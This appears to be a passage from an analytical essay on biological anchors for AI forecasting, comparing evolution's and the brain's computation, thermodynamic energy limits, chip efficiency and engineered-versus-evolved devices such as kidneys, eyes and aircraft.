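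The objection is right about what evolves, but the atom count measures the computation needed to copy all of nature, most of which has nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom offer a better reason to count neurons. An evolutionary program produces variants and tests each one, and testing usually takes the most computation. Testing for intelligence probably means letting a simulated brain develop, learn and think. On this view, neural activity represents the computation used for testing, and the search consists of the variants tried. They cite a rough estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived.

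Engineers rerunning evolution could test variants with much less computation and choose them better. Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Cotra adds that the size of a population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". That range is so wide that we could not work out how much computation a well-designed rerun would need, even from a perfect count of neural activity.

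### Would a rerun succeed?

Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who asked about it would still live on a planet where it had evolved. Our existence therefore doesn't show that a second run of the same length would produce intelligence again.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all possible observers. You are then more likely to exist if intelligence evolves easily, because there would be more observers, and the worry mostly goes away. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from only the observers who actually exist. They all live on planets where intelligence evolved,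 however rare such planets are, so you need other evidence of how easily it evolves.

In a set of slides, Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent after their lineages split from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Since this happened several times on one planet, evolving that much intelligence from such an ancestor is probably not very hard. But the last step, from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's, could still be hard. The common ancestor could also, by luck, have had an unusually good nervous system to build on.

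Ege Erdil estimated the size of the correction using Robin Hanson's model, in which life must pass through several very unlikely steps. Ahuja and Schmidt report his conclusion that it would add at most about six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor. In Hanson's median scenario, only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. The correction is much smaller than 10^20 because the chance of completing all the steps rises steeply with the time available. If there are six hard steps, the chance grows with the sixth power of time, so making up for those odds requires only 10^(20/6), or about 2,000, times as long. With three steps, it requires about five million times as long.

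Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. If hard steps are evenly spaced on average, the last one happened about 300 million years ago. The abilities that distinguish people from other animals seem to have appeared within the last 10 million years, so they may not have required a hard step. Both conclusions depend on Hanson's model, so six orders of magnitude isn't a limit for someone who rejects it.

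### Starting from energy

Erdil has also proposed estimating evolution's computation from the energy Earth receives, about 4×10^24 joules per year. At the temperature of outer space, the Landauer limit, which is the least heat a computer must release to erase one bit, would allow about 10^47 erasures a year with that much energy. Erdil then makes several reductions:

| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
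|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than space | 2 |

That leaves roughly 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 over a billion years, 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

Ahuja and Schmidt repeat the calculation with the energy efficiency of a human brain, and then of a whole human body. They get upper bounds of 6×10^40 and 2×10^40 FLOP, a little below Cotra's estimate, and best guesses about a thousand times lower. But the change in efficiency can't explain such low totals. A brain that uses 20 watts to perform 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2×10^-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, Earth's energy over a billion years would be enough for 2×10^47 FLOP, so their results must also depend on other large reductions.

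This method is attractive because scientists know Earth's energy supply well but can only guess how many ancient worms there were. The later steps lose most of that precision. The result also isn't an upper limit on what rerunning evolution would take, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself.

### Her weights

Cotra considers the long-horizon network a cautious default and thinks there is an 80% chance that it, or something that needs less compute, would be enough. She gives the most weight to the medium horizon because she expects researchers to find ways to shorten horizons that are naturally long. She reserves 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. In the interview, she said that the model's combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

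The evolution anchor has so little weight that raising its estimate by six orders of magnitude would barely change her median. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, would cut the anchor's weight to 3% because modern training methods are much more efficient than evolutionary ones. The objections matter more to people who, like Sempere, had found the anchor persuasive mainly as an upper bound.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Main mismatch of units |
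|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | Treats a baby's evolved brain as an untrained network |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | Applies data needs measured in small networks to one the size of a brain |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | Counts a byte of DNA as one parameter |
| Medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | Same as for the short horizon, with a sample length that matches nothing measured in biology |
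| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | Treats months or years of an animal's life as one training sample |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | Counts nerve signals as steps in a search that works on genes |
| None of these | Higher | 10% | No biological quantity |

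## Energy: watts, heat limits and the brain's 20 watts

The estimates of evolution that start from sunlight rely on the Landauer limit, which also puts an upper bound on a single brain's computation. Estimates of the brain's energy efficiency differ by factors of a million or more, even though a joule is the same in tissue and silicon. They differ because people divide the brain's 20 watts by different quantities and disagree about what other power use to include.

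### The heat released by erasing a bit

Erasing a bit leaves a memory with one possible state where it had two. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T, that takes heat of

E = k × T × ln 2

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the limit is 1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3×10^-21 joules per bit. On 20 watts, the brain can erase at most

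20 joules per second ÷ 2.97×10^-21 joules ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second

The true figure is probably somewhat lower. Carlsmith cites estimates of 10 to 20 watts for the whole brain, with up to 40% used for upkeep such as making proteins. Even combining the lowest power estimate with the highest upkeep share reduces the total by only a factor of about three.

### A ceiling on FLOP/s

A conventional computer erases bits whenever it does arithmetic, because it turns two numbers into one and discards the originals. Carlsmith's "limit method" estimates how many such operations the brain's energy could power, which depends on how much energy each one wastes.

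| Assumed cost of one operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One bit erased | 7×10^21 |
| Eight bits erased, the least for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic | 9×10^20 |
| One molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells run on | 2×10^20 |
| Ten molecules of ATP | 2×10^19 |
| 512 bits erased, as in an efficient 8-bit digital multiplier | 1×10^19 |

These would be firm limits if the brain did conventional arithmetic. Carlsmith extends his bridge example to show why they aren't. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to copy it. If it is steel, its builders may have needed hardly any mortar, and we can't work out from the mortar limit how many bricks would do the same job.

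To get from erasures to FLOP/s, he therefore has to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation.

Physics alone doesn't guarantee that a computation requiring many FLOP must erase many bits. In principle, a machine can carry out any computation reversibly, keeping enough information to work backwards from the output to the input, and so erase almost nothing. For example, splitting a number into its two prime factors can take an enormous number of FLOP, but it need not erase any bits, because the number and its factors determine each other.

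Carlsmith is more convinced by how much heat the brain's parts actually release. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT to send what may be a single bit. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, and Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. A reversible computer would need parts that waste almost no energy, and neurons are large, warm and noisy. This is good evidence, but as Carlsmith says, it hardly uses the Landauer limit. He could have made the same argument from the energy of a spike.

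The resulting ceiling is probably far too high. Open Philanthropy's notes on a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan compare the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Kaplan still thought the method was useful as an argument against the view that matching a brain requires a very detailed biophysical simulation. If Carlsmith's premises hold, matching a brain doesn't require the 10^25 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for simulating each cell's metabolism, let alone the 10^43 for simulating single molecules.

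### How close is the brain to the limit?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature allows. He attributes this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of their fibres before they can fire again. He says the enzyme that makes ATP may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine it.

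The ion pumps show that the brain is wasteful, but deriving a factor of half a million also requires an estimate of how much useful computing the brain does. Dividing the limit of 7×10^21 bit erasures per second by half a million gives 1.4×10^16 useful bit operations per second. Using Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s instead, and counting one erasure per FLOP, the brain is between 70,000 and 700 million times less efficient than the limit. Yudkowsky's figure is reasonable, but it is as uncertain as the FLOP/s estimates.

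The writer Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what is practical. He starts from reliability. In a conventional switch, the chance that heat flips a bit by accident is roughly

error rate = e^(−E/kT)

where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At room temperature, 0.1 electronvolts gives an error about 2% of the time, and 1 electronvolt gives one in about 10^17. The Landauer limit is only about 0.02 electronvolts, so a reliable switch that throws away its energy each time uses around fifty times as much.

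He then estimates the power the brain needs for signalling. The brain has about 10^9 metres of nerve fibre, or 10^18 nanometres. If each nanometre dissipates 10^-19 joules per bit and fibres carry 10 bits per second on average, signalling takes about 1 watt. For the synapses, he assumes that the brain multiplies with noisy analog signals. Analog precision of b bits takes about 2^(2b) charged particles, so 8 bits takes about 65,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, each multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second take 0.1 to 1 watt. His total is 1 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 to 20 watts a real brain uses.

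*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that physics requires almost none of the energy in Cannell's estimate. A machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place when it erases the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A machine also doesn't have to multiply in analog. The reply's minimum for an 8-bit digital multiplication is 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000.

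That minimum is too low for any multiplier now in use, because it counts only the two input numbers. The 512 erasures in Carlsmith's example would take about 10 electronvolts at the Landauer limit. Cannell's figure is still hundreds of times higher. It also depends heavily on the precision he assumes. At the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues estimated in rats, an analog multiplication would need about a hundredth of the energy it needs at 8 bits.

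Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every signal. He considers optical connections too bulky for a chip's short wires and superconducting ones impractical, and says that hardly anyone works on reversible computing. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This removes much of the disagreement, because Yudkowsky compares the brain's heat with the minimum physics allows for any machine, while Cannell compares it with the minimum for a machine that has the brain's wiring and computes in roughly the same way.

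Physicists whom Carlsmith interviewed give some support to each side. Metabolic energy use matters a great deal in evolution, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) reports that the brain's massive energy use creates a presumption that evolution has highly optimised it. But Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) reports that Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Both could easily be right, because evolution can minimise the energy a spike uses without finding a better way to send a signal.

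Yudkowsky and Cannell both want to know how far machines could surpass brains, and that depends only partly on heat per operation. A better program that needs a thousandth of the operations would use about a thousandth of the energy on any given hardware. If the brain is already efficient, engineers have less to gain from better chips, but they could still build machines that use more energy than a brain does.

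### FLOP/s per watt

Nvidia rates its B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, at about 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, with a maximum power of about 1,000 watts. That is 2.25×10^12 FLOP/s per watt, about seven times as much as the V100 in Carlsmith's report. The table compares this with a 20-watt brain under different estimates of the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. The last column assumes electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

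| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP/s per watt | Power needed with B200s | Compared with the brain | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5×10^11 | 4.4 watts | A fifth as much | $4 |
| 10^15 | 5×10^13 | 440 watts | 22 times | $390 |
| 10^17 | 5×10^15 | 44 kilowatts | 2,200 times | $39,000 |
| 7×10^21 | 3.5×10^20 | 3.1 gigawatts | 160 million times | $2.7 billion |

The chip and the brain are equally efficient if matching a brain takes 4.5×10^13 FLOP/s, a figure within Carlsmith's range. So whether the brain is far more efficient than a chip depends mostly on how much computing the brain does. At 4-bit precision, the B200's rated speed is about four times as high, which would raise the break-even point to about 1.8×10^14 FLOP/s.

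Real machines do worse than the table suggests. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, and a data centre uses further power for cooling and networking. Memory can increase the power needed per mind much more. A B200 has about 190 gigabytes, so storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take over 500 chips drawing half a megawatt. Running a single mind at the speed of a brain, they would use about 26,000 times as much power as the brain does. If some 1,200 minds ran at once on the same stored connections, each would need only the 440 watts in the table. Cannell makes a similar calculation for chips of 2021 and gets about a kilowatt per mind. The comparison therefore depends on how many minds share the machine's stored connections, whereas a brain can't share its synapses with others.

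### Energy as a barrier to superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need more power than civilisation can supply. They multiply four numbers:

power = power of a brain × inefficiency of computers × number of brains to beat × margin of superiority

The calculation uses 12 watts for the brain's power. It uses a margin of 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. For the number of brains, it uses the world's population, 8 billion, on the grounds that people achieve things as a group.

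For the inefficiency, they use a simulation by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which models brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. They scale this up to a human brain, correct for the slow speed, and conclude that computers are 2.7×10^13 times less efficient than brains. The product is

12 watts × 2.7×10^13 × 8×10^9 × 3 ≈ 7.8×10^24 watts

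Each second, such a machine would use about two years' worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Outdoing just one brain by the same margin would take 9.7×10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. (Their own inputs give about a quarter of this, since 2.7 gigawatts is 2.25×10^8 times 12 watts and they use 9×10^8.)

These totals change a lot with the assumptions. Stiefel and Coggan's preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, counts 8 million brains instead of 8 billion and assumes the simulation runs ten times slower, which gives 7.8×10^22 watts. Its most optimistic case, for one brain and a less detailed model, comes to 10^13 watts.

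The argument depends almost entirely on the simulation. The simulation is meant to reproduce the tissue's biology, so its power use shows how much power it takes to copy neurons in that much detail. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy a brain's structure, but insist that it must do as much computation. Their only measurement of that amount comes from the simulation. Scaled up to a human brain in real time, the simulation would perform about 4×10^23 FLOP/s, about sixty times Carlsmith's highest upper bound. If his premises are right, most of that arithmetic can't correspond to useful work in the brain.

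Newer chips weaken the conclusion even if we accept the simulation. B200s could perform 4×10^23 FLOP/s on about 200 gigawatts at their rated speed, or 600 gigawatts with the margin of three. The larger figure is half of US generating capacity, rather than 800 times that capacity. A detailed simulation would probably run well below the rated speed and need more precise arithmetic, so it would use more power than this. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, B200s would need only 1.3 kilowatts with the same margin.

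Progress in AI also counts against the premise. Stiefel and Coggan exclude "written text production" as evidence of human-level intelligence and say that no clever program can replace the brain's complexity. But AI has succeeded at conversation and olympiad mathematics without using anything like the power of a country for each answer. Their example of building a footpath has held up better, since robots still struggle with that kind of work. However, their equation doesn't explain why mathematics should take so much less energy than laying stones.

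*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* makes a less extreme version of the argument, saying that AI is already reaching a limit where very small gains require exponentially more energy. AI's total energy use is growing, but the energy used per answer can fall. Kimi K3 has a quarter of LLaMa-3.1-405B's active parameters, so it needs only about a quarter of the arithmetic for each token.

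Energy limits how many machines people can run and what they can afford to use them for. Machines with three times the computing power of all 8 billion human brains, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, would need about 10^13 watts with B200s, nine times US generating capacity. Nobody could build that soon. But a single machine at Carlsmith's physical ceiling would need over three million chips and about 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. It would be extremely expensive, but a government or a very large company could attempt it. If the requirement is nearer 10^15 FLOP/s, electricity would cost about a dollar a day per machine, and a forecaster should worry more about the price of the chips and whether anyone has a suitable program.

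### Energy per task and energy to train

When an interviewer in New Delhi asked about AI's electricity use on 20 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). In that energy he included 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

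Altman thought the fair test was to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure. In 2025, Epoch AI put a typical ChatGPT query at about 0.3 watt-hours, Google put a median Gemini text prompt at 0.24, and Altman put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34, or about 1,200 joules. A brain uses that much in a minute, and a whole body, at about 100 watts, uses it in 12 seconds.

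If a person would need ten minutes to write the same answer, the model uses a tenth as much energy as the brain and a fiftieth as much as the body. A person who knows the answer at once uses less energy than the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman's figure predates GPT-5 and that energy use varies with the complexity of the query. An agent that calls a model thousands of times for one job could easily use more energy than a person would. Giving the job to a machine also saves almost none of the brain's energy, because the brain uses nearly the same power when idle.

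Training Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP, which would use 62,000 megawatt-hours at the B200's rated efficiency. The real total must have been higher, since chips don't run at their rated speed throughout. The next table compares this minimum with four ways of counting the energy behind one educated adult. The assumptions are 100 watts for a body, 10 kilowatts for an American's share of national energy use, and an average life of 30 years for everyone who has ever lived.

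| What counts as training the person | Megawatt-hours | Grok 4's training is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| The brain, for 20 years | 3.5 | 18,000 people |
| All food, for 20 years | 17.5 | 3,500 people |
| An American's share of energy use, for 20 years | 1,750 | 35 people |
| Food for everyone who has ever lived | 2.6×10^12 | One 40-millionth of the total |

Anyone can get the answer they want by choosing which row of the table to use. If we count only the 20 years of food Altman mentions, the model still uses thousands of times more energy than the person. If we also count heating, transport and industry, the ratio falls to a few dozen, but then we would have to count the factories that made the chips too.

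The training energy behind each task also depends on how much work follows the training. An upbringing produces one person, while developers can train a model once and run many copies of it. Spread over an 80,000-hour career, 20 years of food adds about 220 watt-hours to each working hour, eleven times what the brain uses in that hour. Spread over 100 billion queries, 62,000 megawatt-hours of training energy adds about 0.6 watt-hours to each, more than Altman's figure for answering it. Over a trillion queries, it adds about 0.06 watt-hours to each.

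The 100 billion ancestors should not count in the language model's favour. If we include their food in the energy needed to produce an educated adult, we have to include it for the model too, because people wrote its training text, worked out the mathematics behind it and designed its chips.

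## How engineered devices compare with evolved ones

Nobody can measure the gap factor between brains and machines without a machine that matches a brain. But engineers have built substitutes for kidneys, eyes and wings. If engineered devices trailed evolved ones by about the same ratio in every field, a forecaster could measure that ratio in fields like these and apply it to brains. Cotra relied partly on such ratios when she set the factor at ten.

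There is a theoretical reason to hope for a steady ratio. Evolution and engineering both search for good designs. If both are still far from the best possible design, how well each does may depend mainly on the strength of its search and little on the kind of object. In that case, the gap between evolved and engineered versions should be similar even for very different devices.

### Christiano's survey

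Paul Christiano checked this informally by comparing a few devices with their nearest biological equivalents. The payback period in the table is how long something must run to produce or store as much energy as was used to make it.

| Device | Evolved equivalent | Measure | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 1 to 2 worse |
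| Solar panel | Plant | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Plant | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Fuel synthesis plant | Liver | Payback period | 2 worse |
| Camera | Eye | Performance for the power used | 3 to 4 worse |
| Motors | Muscles | Energy used in moving | 2 worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse |

He concluded that engineered devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as evolved ones for the same performance, and that manufacturing widens the gap by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He was surprised by how consistent the gap was.

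The gap between engineered and evolved devices is not very consistent. In the six rows that describe devices in use, the devices range from ten times better than nature to several thousand times worse. The median is about 1.75 orders of magnitude worse, or a factor of 56, which is a slightly smaller gap than his summary gives.

Some of the entries also depend heavily on rough assumptions. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages about 170 watts. Christiano guessed that kidneys use energy in proportion to their mass, or about 0.5 watts. On that estimate, the machine uses 340 times as much. But kidneys use more energy than their mass suggests, roughly 7 to 10% of the body's resting energy, or 6 to 8 watts, which would reduce the ratio to between 20 and 30.

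He compared the eye with a camera from 2003 that needed ten times the power, had a tenth of the resolution in time and was a hundred times less precise. Multiplying these gives a factor of 10,000. He reduced this somewhat because the published figures for the eye combine its best performance under different conditions. For example, they give the sharpness at the centre of the visual field, although most of the field is much blurrier.

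The entry for motors is based on rough notes. One robot arm weighs 20 kilograms without its power source and lifts 5, while a human arm weighs about 4 kilograms and lifts 20, so the human arm lifts twenty times as much relative to its weight. The chip's deficit depends on how much computing the brain does, as the last section showed.

Solar panels are the one case where engineered devices outperform evolved ones, and the size of their advantage depends on what one counts as a plant's output. The best solar cells turn about 39% of sunlight into electricity. Photosynthesis can turn at most about 28% into the molecules that power a plant's cells, which gives solar cells an advantage of about 1.4 times. The advantage is about 4 times if the output is sugar (at most about 9%) and about 10 times if it is the harvestable material from crops (3 to 6%).

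### Turning dollars into energy

Manufacturing is harder to compare with biological growth, because factories report their costs in money, while organisms use energy from food. Christiano converted prices to energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. A utility-scale solar plant cost about $1 per watt, equivalent to 20 kilowatt-hours. One watt of panel takes 20,000 hours of full sun to produce that much energy, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double their mass in about half a day, which is 8,000 times faster.

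He compared the liver with a factory that stores energy by using electricity to make gas and then liquefying it. The factory would need about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to build it. A liver contains about 2,500 kilocalories, and he guessed that it could store 5,000 a day as fat if the whole organ did that job, so it would need 12 hours to store as much energy as it contains. This makes the factory about 1,700 times slower. His table gives the difference as only two orders of magnitude, perhaps because he thought the comparison unfair to engineers, whose factory starts from electricity, a more useful form of energy than sugar.

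Converting a chip's price into kilowatt-hours favours biology, because the price includes wages, research, patents and profit, while the method counts only food for a brain. On this basis, twenty V100s take 1.2 million kilowatt-hours to make and a brain takes 2, a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude. Christiano lowered this to five in his notes and four in his table. He thought the conversion might overstate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

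He also ran a check that failed. He calculated from the calories in a leaf that a plant should take about a minute to capture as much energy as went into making it, which is over a hundred times faster than any plant grows. Part of the discrepancy arose because he gave leaves a mass of 20 to 50 grams per square metre but then used 40 grams for ten square metres, which should weigh 200 to 500 grams. He said he had little confidence in his manufacturing estimates.

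Christiano wanted a more representative sample but admitted it was hard to say what one would be. He noticed that his own left out the largest efficiency gaps, because an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the real one would often be useless to a patient, so nobody tries to make it. Starting from organs also biases the sample in the opposite direction by leaving out everything that machines do and bodies don't, such as sending radio signals or flying faster than sound.

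### An albatross and a Boeing 747

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) looks at a single problem in more depth, with the same aim of learning what to expect from AI. It compares two animals and nine flying machines on two measures. One is the distance flown per unit of energy. The other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass. These are six of the eleven:

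| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedalled by its pilot) | 0.19 to 0.46 | 2 to 4.6 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

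The albatross is the most efficient flying animal when measured by mass times distance per unit of energy, and it is 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine, the 747. When measured by distance per unit of energy, the best animal is the butterfly, which is 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

The albatross and the 747 show where the difference comes from. On one megajoule, the energy in about two tablespoons of jet fuel, the albatross flies 240 kilometres and the 747 flies 2.1 metres. That is a ratio of

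240 ÷ 0.0021 ≈ 114,000

But the 747 weighs about 290,000 kilograms and the albatross about 9, so the aeroplane moves 32,000 times as much mass. Dividing one by the other gives

114,000 ÷ 32,000 ≈ 3.6

With the same fuel, the bird and the aeroplane differ by five orders of magnitude or by about half an order of magnitude, depending only on the unit of comparison.

The choice of metric can change whether the animal or the aircraft is more efficient. The butterfly flies over ten million times as far as the 747 per unit of energy, but the 747 is ahead on mass times distance per unit of energy. The choice also affects whether engineers appear to have made progress. From the Wright Flyer to the 747, mass times distance per unit of energy rose about fifteenfold, while distance per unit of energy fell by a factor of about sixty.

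For an airline, mass times distance is a more sensible measure than distance alone, although passengers times distance, on which an albatross would score zero, would be better still. Distance matters more to an animal looking for food, which has no use for extra mass. AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized purely for either measure. But it finds it suggestive that all eleven flyers fall within two orders of magnitude by mass times distance, while only eight do by distance alone. There may be some natural limit on mass times distance that further effort wouldn't easily beat.

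People comparing flying machines with birds can specify the task and choose a suitable unit. But thinking has no agreed unit, so a forecaster who uses a ratio from flight to compare machines with brains has to choose which ratio to use without knowing what the equivalent of mass would be.

### From kidneys to algorithms

Cotra says her report grew out of discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei. She arrived at her gap factor, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), by combining ratios between evolved and designed systems with comparisons between AI systems and animals that seemed to have similar computing power. For example, she thought DeepMind's StarCraft player was about as impressive as a honeybee, though Alexander wonders what ability that comparison is based on.

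Each order of magnitude in the gap adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to her training total. If she had used Christiano's range of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, without her discount for a model that does less than a person, the gap would have added 3.6 to 5.4.

Cotra estimated that the machines of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, based on reference points such as dialysis machines, solar panels and the V100. In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, a reader commenting on Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, objected that most of these reference points had little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander, who had not heard this objection before, reprinted the comment in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed the problem.

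The objection is serious because Cotra's own model assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. Over twenty years, that is 7 to 10 doublings, or a factor of 100 to 1,000. On that assumption, an estimate of the starting point that is the same in 2000 and 2020 misses 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of progress, which is as large as the gap she was trying to measure.

The V100 is a partial exception. By Christiano's figures, an ordinary processor in 2000 delivered several thousand times fewer FLOP/s per watt than the V100, though he thought the true improvement was closer to a thousandfold. A survey in 2000 would therefore have found chips much further behind the brain. But this makes the chip a worse guide to algorithms, because FLOP/s per watt measures how much energy an operation takes, while Cotra needed to know how many operations it takes to do what a brain does. A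 chip could become a thousand times more efficient without reducing the number of operations any program needs, and her model already accounts for cheaper hardware separately.

Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals by neuron count, which he hoped would partly avoid the problem. That seems right in principle, because the comparison depends on the state of the algorithms. A vision program from 2000 could not have matched a bee at sorting pictures. But when Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy made the bee comparison, he estimated that the classifier needed about a thousandth of the bee's computing power. The evidence that bears most directly on algorithms therefore points in the opposite direction from the comparisons with kidneys and cameras.

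Alexander also raised a more general doubt in the 2022 article. Telescopes form images the same way as the lenses of our eyes, but differ from them by so many orders of magnitude in every important respect that comparing the two makes little sense. Christiano's gap of 3 to 4 for the eye would have been quite different if he had picked a telescope or an X-ray camera. Nobody knows yet which kind of instrument AI will resemble when compared with minds.

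### Birds, engines and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a January 2021 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that even if the brain is far more efficient than anything engineers can build, this is almost no evidence that human-level AI is a long way off, though many people treat it as such.

He asks what the brain would look like if AI were easy, for example if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough. Evolution would still have produced the small, intricate and efficient brain we have. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would have trouble fitting through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would leave an animal exposed to predators for much longer. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so refining the brain took little extra testing. A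 blank brain that could learn anything might also learn to want something other than offspring, so some of the brain's complexity may direct its abilities rather than provide them. We would see the same brain whether AI was easy or hard, so observing it doesn't show which is true.

Kokotajlo imagines the same dispute in the late 1800s. A sceptic about flying machines could have said that birds flap, that they steer in ways no one understood, and that they soar for long distances without moving their wings. All of this was true, but the first aeroplanes flew without solving most of these problems. Measured by mass times distance, the Wright Flyer was also about fifty times less efficient than an albatross. A bird that inefficient would have died, but the Wrights only needed more petrol. If AI is similar, a hundredfold or thousandfold gap in efficiency is the extra cost of running a crude design,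 and doesn't measure how hard it is to find one.

Kokotajlo then makes a bolder claim, that the date of the aeroplane could have been forecast from a biological anchor. He guessed that the important quantity was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that people would fly soon after engines matched bird muscle. He had begun writing before a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on engines of the period. The graph shows the ratio rising steadily and reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo infers that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade of its invention.

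The data are incomplete, many of the steam-engine figures are for whole locomotives, and the line for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts, probably rightly, that better data would change the picture much. But it is doubtful that the line for birds marks a real threshold. Kokotajlo notes that human muscle, even in fit people at peak effort, produces only about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle. Yet a man pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel in 1979. With light enough materials, flight takes much less power than the line for birds suggests, so the match in the 1900s depended partly on the materials then available for building wings.

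During the decades when engines improved, builders also learned about wings, gliders and control, and a graph of engine power can't show what would have happened without that knowledge. Kokotajlo answers that stronger engines make the design problem easier. As an example, he described a crude U-shaped craft that anyone could build with engines a hundred times more powerful, with rotors on the tips and a low centre of gravity meant to keep it steady. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft. In a review he later added to *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he stands by the argument but says the mistake made him take "somewhat more seriously" the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

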